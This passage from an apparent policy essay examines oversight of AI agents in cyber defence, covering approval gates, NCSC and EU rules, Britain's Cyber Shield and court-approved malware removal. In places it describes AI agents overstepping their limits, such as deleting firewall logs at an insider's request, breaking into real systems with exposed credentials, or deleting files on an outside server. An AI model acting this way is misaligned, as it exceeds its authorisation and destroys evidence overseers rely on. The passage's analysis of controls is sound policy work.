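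- A person approves high-impact actions in advance, along with others where a mistake would be costly. The examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
- If an agent asks to delete logs, the request waits until a person has reviewed it.

The first recommendation stops an agent from avoiding the approval gate by classifying a payment shutdown as "routine". The third follows from one of the guidance's scenarios, in which an insider asks an update agent to install a fix and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In the bank's case, the deleted logs might be the only record of how the intruder got in.

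The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This would catch random errors but would be much less effective against errors the agents share, as CrowdStrike's tests shared the assumption about the 21st value. Agents running on the same language model probably share quite a few errors.

The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. This is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, because payment can wait, but it fits defence poorly. An intruder will carry on during the delay, as the Capita case showed, so a security agent's default when uncertain should depend on the action it is considering.

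The NCSC issued interim guidance in August 2026 in response to several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised, according to Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The guidance sorts agents by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, and tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* lists further measures, including an emergency shutdown and logs that tie each action to a specific system or user. Shutting down a defensive agent is more complicated than shutting down most others, because it also removes a defence. An attacker who can make the agent visibly misbehave may get the organisation to switch it off.

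The US government has given mixed guidance on using AI agents in cyber defence. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. CISA and the National Security Agency then endorsed guidance that limits agents to low-risk tasks. An agency could follow both by quickly adopting agents to read logs and draft reports, but using them to contain a serious attack is hard to describe as low-risk.

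### Machines that control physical equipment

In an industrial plant, the wrong response can injure somebody. Isolating the computer that displays the pressure in a gas pipe may leave operators unable to see the pressure rising, whereas isolating an office laptop stops only one person from working. An automatic restart after a software fix is harmless in most offices at midnight, but it could interrupt a chemical process that takes 30 hours.

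For such systems, the joint guidance refers readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which several countries' agencies published in December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The principles keep people responsible for safety and advise against relying on language models for safety decisions, but they allow AI to detect unusual readings and suggest what an operator should check.

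A practical compromise is to let software disconnect the plant from the office network when ransomware appears in the office, leaving the plant running under local control. The plant's engineers would need to confirm beforehand that it can run that way, and for how long. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office systems in May 2021, people at the company decided to shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations in the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. A tested way to keep pumping without the office systems might have helped them more than any faster detection tool.

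### Why the EU AI Act mostly leaves these tools out

If an automated defence system counts as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. This is closer to having a human on the loop than an approval gate, since Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's preamble, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool that only blocks addresses and isolates laptops therefore almost certainly falls outside Article 14, even at a power company.

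The status of some products is less clear. If the same software also decided when to trip a turbine, its maker could no longer say it served only cybersecurity. The list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees for suspicious activity might qualify if managers used the scores in appraisals or dismissals. The bank could lower that risk by keeping the scores within the security team, which would also be fairer to the loan officer.

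The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In its simplification package of November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. The date matters little for most buyers of security software, since they will get a stop button by asking the supplier for one.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The UK wants to build automated defence on a national scale. In July 2026 the NCSC set out plans for Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the six functions it would need:

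1. Agents reliable and explainable enough for users to let them change live systems.
2. A secure way for agents to cooperate, both inside single organisations and in national operations.
3. Automated discovery and repair of flaws.
4. A way to share what one organisation's agents learn, so that others can detect and contain the same threat.
5. Automated scanning of important internet addresses, to show how exposed the country is.
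6. Automated action across the whole country, such as blocking known malicious domains.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The July plan gave no timetable. Two months earlier, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, had spoken of a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

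Most agents would work under the control of the organisation that owns the systems, within limits set by the owner, government bodies or regulators. This is the right starting point because owners know their own systems best, but it gets harder when the limits conflict. For example, a regulator may want a fix installed within an hour while a bank forbids restarts during settlement. The agent's instructions should specify in advance which rule takes priority.

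National blocking takes the decision away from individual organisations. Blocking a domain that exists only to control malware could protect millions of people whose employers don't use threat feeds. But a national list can also cut off hundreds of innocent sites that share an IP address with the target, as happened with Italy's Piracy Shield. Blocking a domain is usually more precise than blocking an IP address, though a single domain can also host many people's pages. The NCSC could apply the low-regret test to British traffic as a whole and set up a public page where owners of blocked sites can complain.

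Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the idea but doubted that it could be delivered. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching would keep most organisations well below machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked whether anyone would fix the problems a national scanner found, or whether the findings would "simply disappear into the abyss". The notification experiments suggest that Marriott's objection is the stronger one.

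Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests companies' defences, argued that most victims are compromised through weak passwords and poor configuration rather than sophisticated AI. GAO reports that in February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to compromise devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The case partly supports Jepson, because stopping the attack wouldn't have required better defensive AI, but AI did let one unskilled person try it widely. An agent that only finds accounts without a second check and keeps reminding their owners to add one might be the most useful part of Cyber Shield.

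### The NCSC's case against relying on agents yet

The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield but is telling organisations not to wait for it. *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon's September article for the NCSC, begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker needs to work out whether a flaw is exploitable or how to avoid detection, while a defender may know exactly what to do and still need a budget, a time when the system can be offline, and a manager willing to accept the risk. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of a firewall change that nobody will approve because nobody is sure what it might break.

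According to Martin, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that no one has yet worked out how to make autonomous actions safe enough to deploy. Organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts, and keep improving their security in the traditional way. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defence.

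This is persuasive for agents that install fixes or shut down services. It goes too far if "each action" includes blocking an address that nobody in the organisation has ever used. The Johns Hopkins trials automated that decision with ordinary playbooks.

The political problem is also easier to solve in advance, when the head of payments can approve a whole class of actions at once. By Chismon's argument, the bank can therefore automate responses without involving a person each time, as long as somebody owns every rule. That is hard to arrange when an AI agent invents its own response, because nobody has agreed to the action it chooses.

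### Removing malware from other people's machines

In the United States and Japan, a government agency can carry out operations that the bank may not, if somebody outside the agency gives permission.

In early 2021 intruders used flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail server software to plant web shells, which are small programs that let them return later. Many owners removed the web shells after Microsoft released fixes in March, but hundreds of US servers still had them weeks later. With a warrant from a federal court in Texas, the FBI copied the remaining web shells of one hacking group as evidence, then sent each a command to delete itself. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards. It didn't fix the flaws or look for other malware, so an owner who never read the message still had a vulnerable server.

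Later operations were broader:

- In August 2023 the FBI took over the servers that controlled Qakbot, malware on more than 700,000 computers worldwide, and used them to send infected machines an uninstaller.
- In an operation announced in January 2024, it removed malware from hundreds of small-office and home routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their traffic. It also changed settings to prevent reinfection. Owners could undo those changes by restarting the router, though this left it open to attack again.
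- By January 2025 it had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,258 US computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to make the malware delete itself, and the FBI tested the command before using it. Internet providers then notified the owners.

In these cases, a judge approves a method, a category of machine and a period, and software then carries out the same step thousands of times without the judge examining each computer. Human judgement is useful at the approval stage because the important questions are whether the command could break anything and whether it reaches only infected machines. Having a person approve the step separately for each of 4,258 computers would add nothing. The approach suits malware that has been on machines for weeks, but it is much too slow to stop an intruder who will finish within hours.

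Acting without owners' consent is easier to defend than failing to tell them afterwards. A warning beforehand could alert the hackers, and the notification studies suggest that most owners wouldn't have acted on it. But an owner who is never told can't check what else the intruder left, or notice that the removal broke something. The changes made in the router operation were easy to reverse, which is an advantage, but an owner who didn't know about them could reverse them by accident.

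Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, allows the police to enter and disable servers used for an attack, including servers abroad. In the most serious cases, the armed forces may do so too. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, but if there is no time, the authorities may notify it afterwards. For a server in another country, they must also consult the foreign minister. The law set late 2026 as the deadline for these powers to take effect.

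The emergency exception could matter more than the rule, because nearly every attack looks urgent to the people handling it. Intruders move in minutes, so an agency could honestly claim that it never has time to ask the commission first. The commission should publish how many operations used the exception and how many of those it would have refused. If most operations turn out to be emergencies, the commission could approve narrow methods in advance, much as American judges do, and let agents or officers apply them within those limits.

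Disabling a server abroad also risks a dispute with the country where it stands, particularly if the server turns out to belong to a hospital. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a 2026 policy paper, argues that current rules lack safeguards for autonomous defence with effects across borders. It proposes limits based on human judgement, explicit thresholds at which a person must step in, auditable records, and ways for countries to coordinate. The thresholds are the most urgent of these, because AI agents don't reliably notice where one organisation's systems end. Martin reports that in security tests during the summer of 2026, AI models made by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as using login details that somebody had left exposed.

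The bank's own agent could make the same mistake. If it followed the stolen files to the dental practice's server and found a password that worked, it might delete them as a routine clean-up step. The bank should prevent this by blocking the agent's network access to all outside machines except those it needs for lookups and notices. A person at the bank can ring the hosting company and the police and ask them to preserve a copy of the server before anyone deletes the files, since it may hold evidence of where else the intruder has been.
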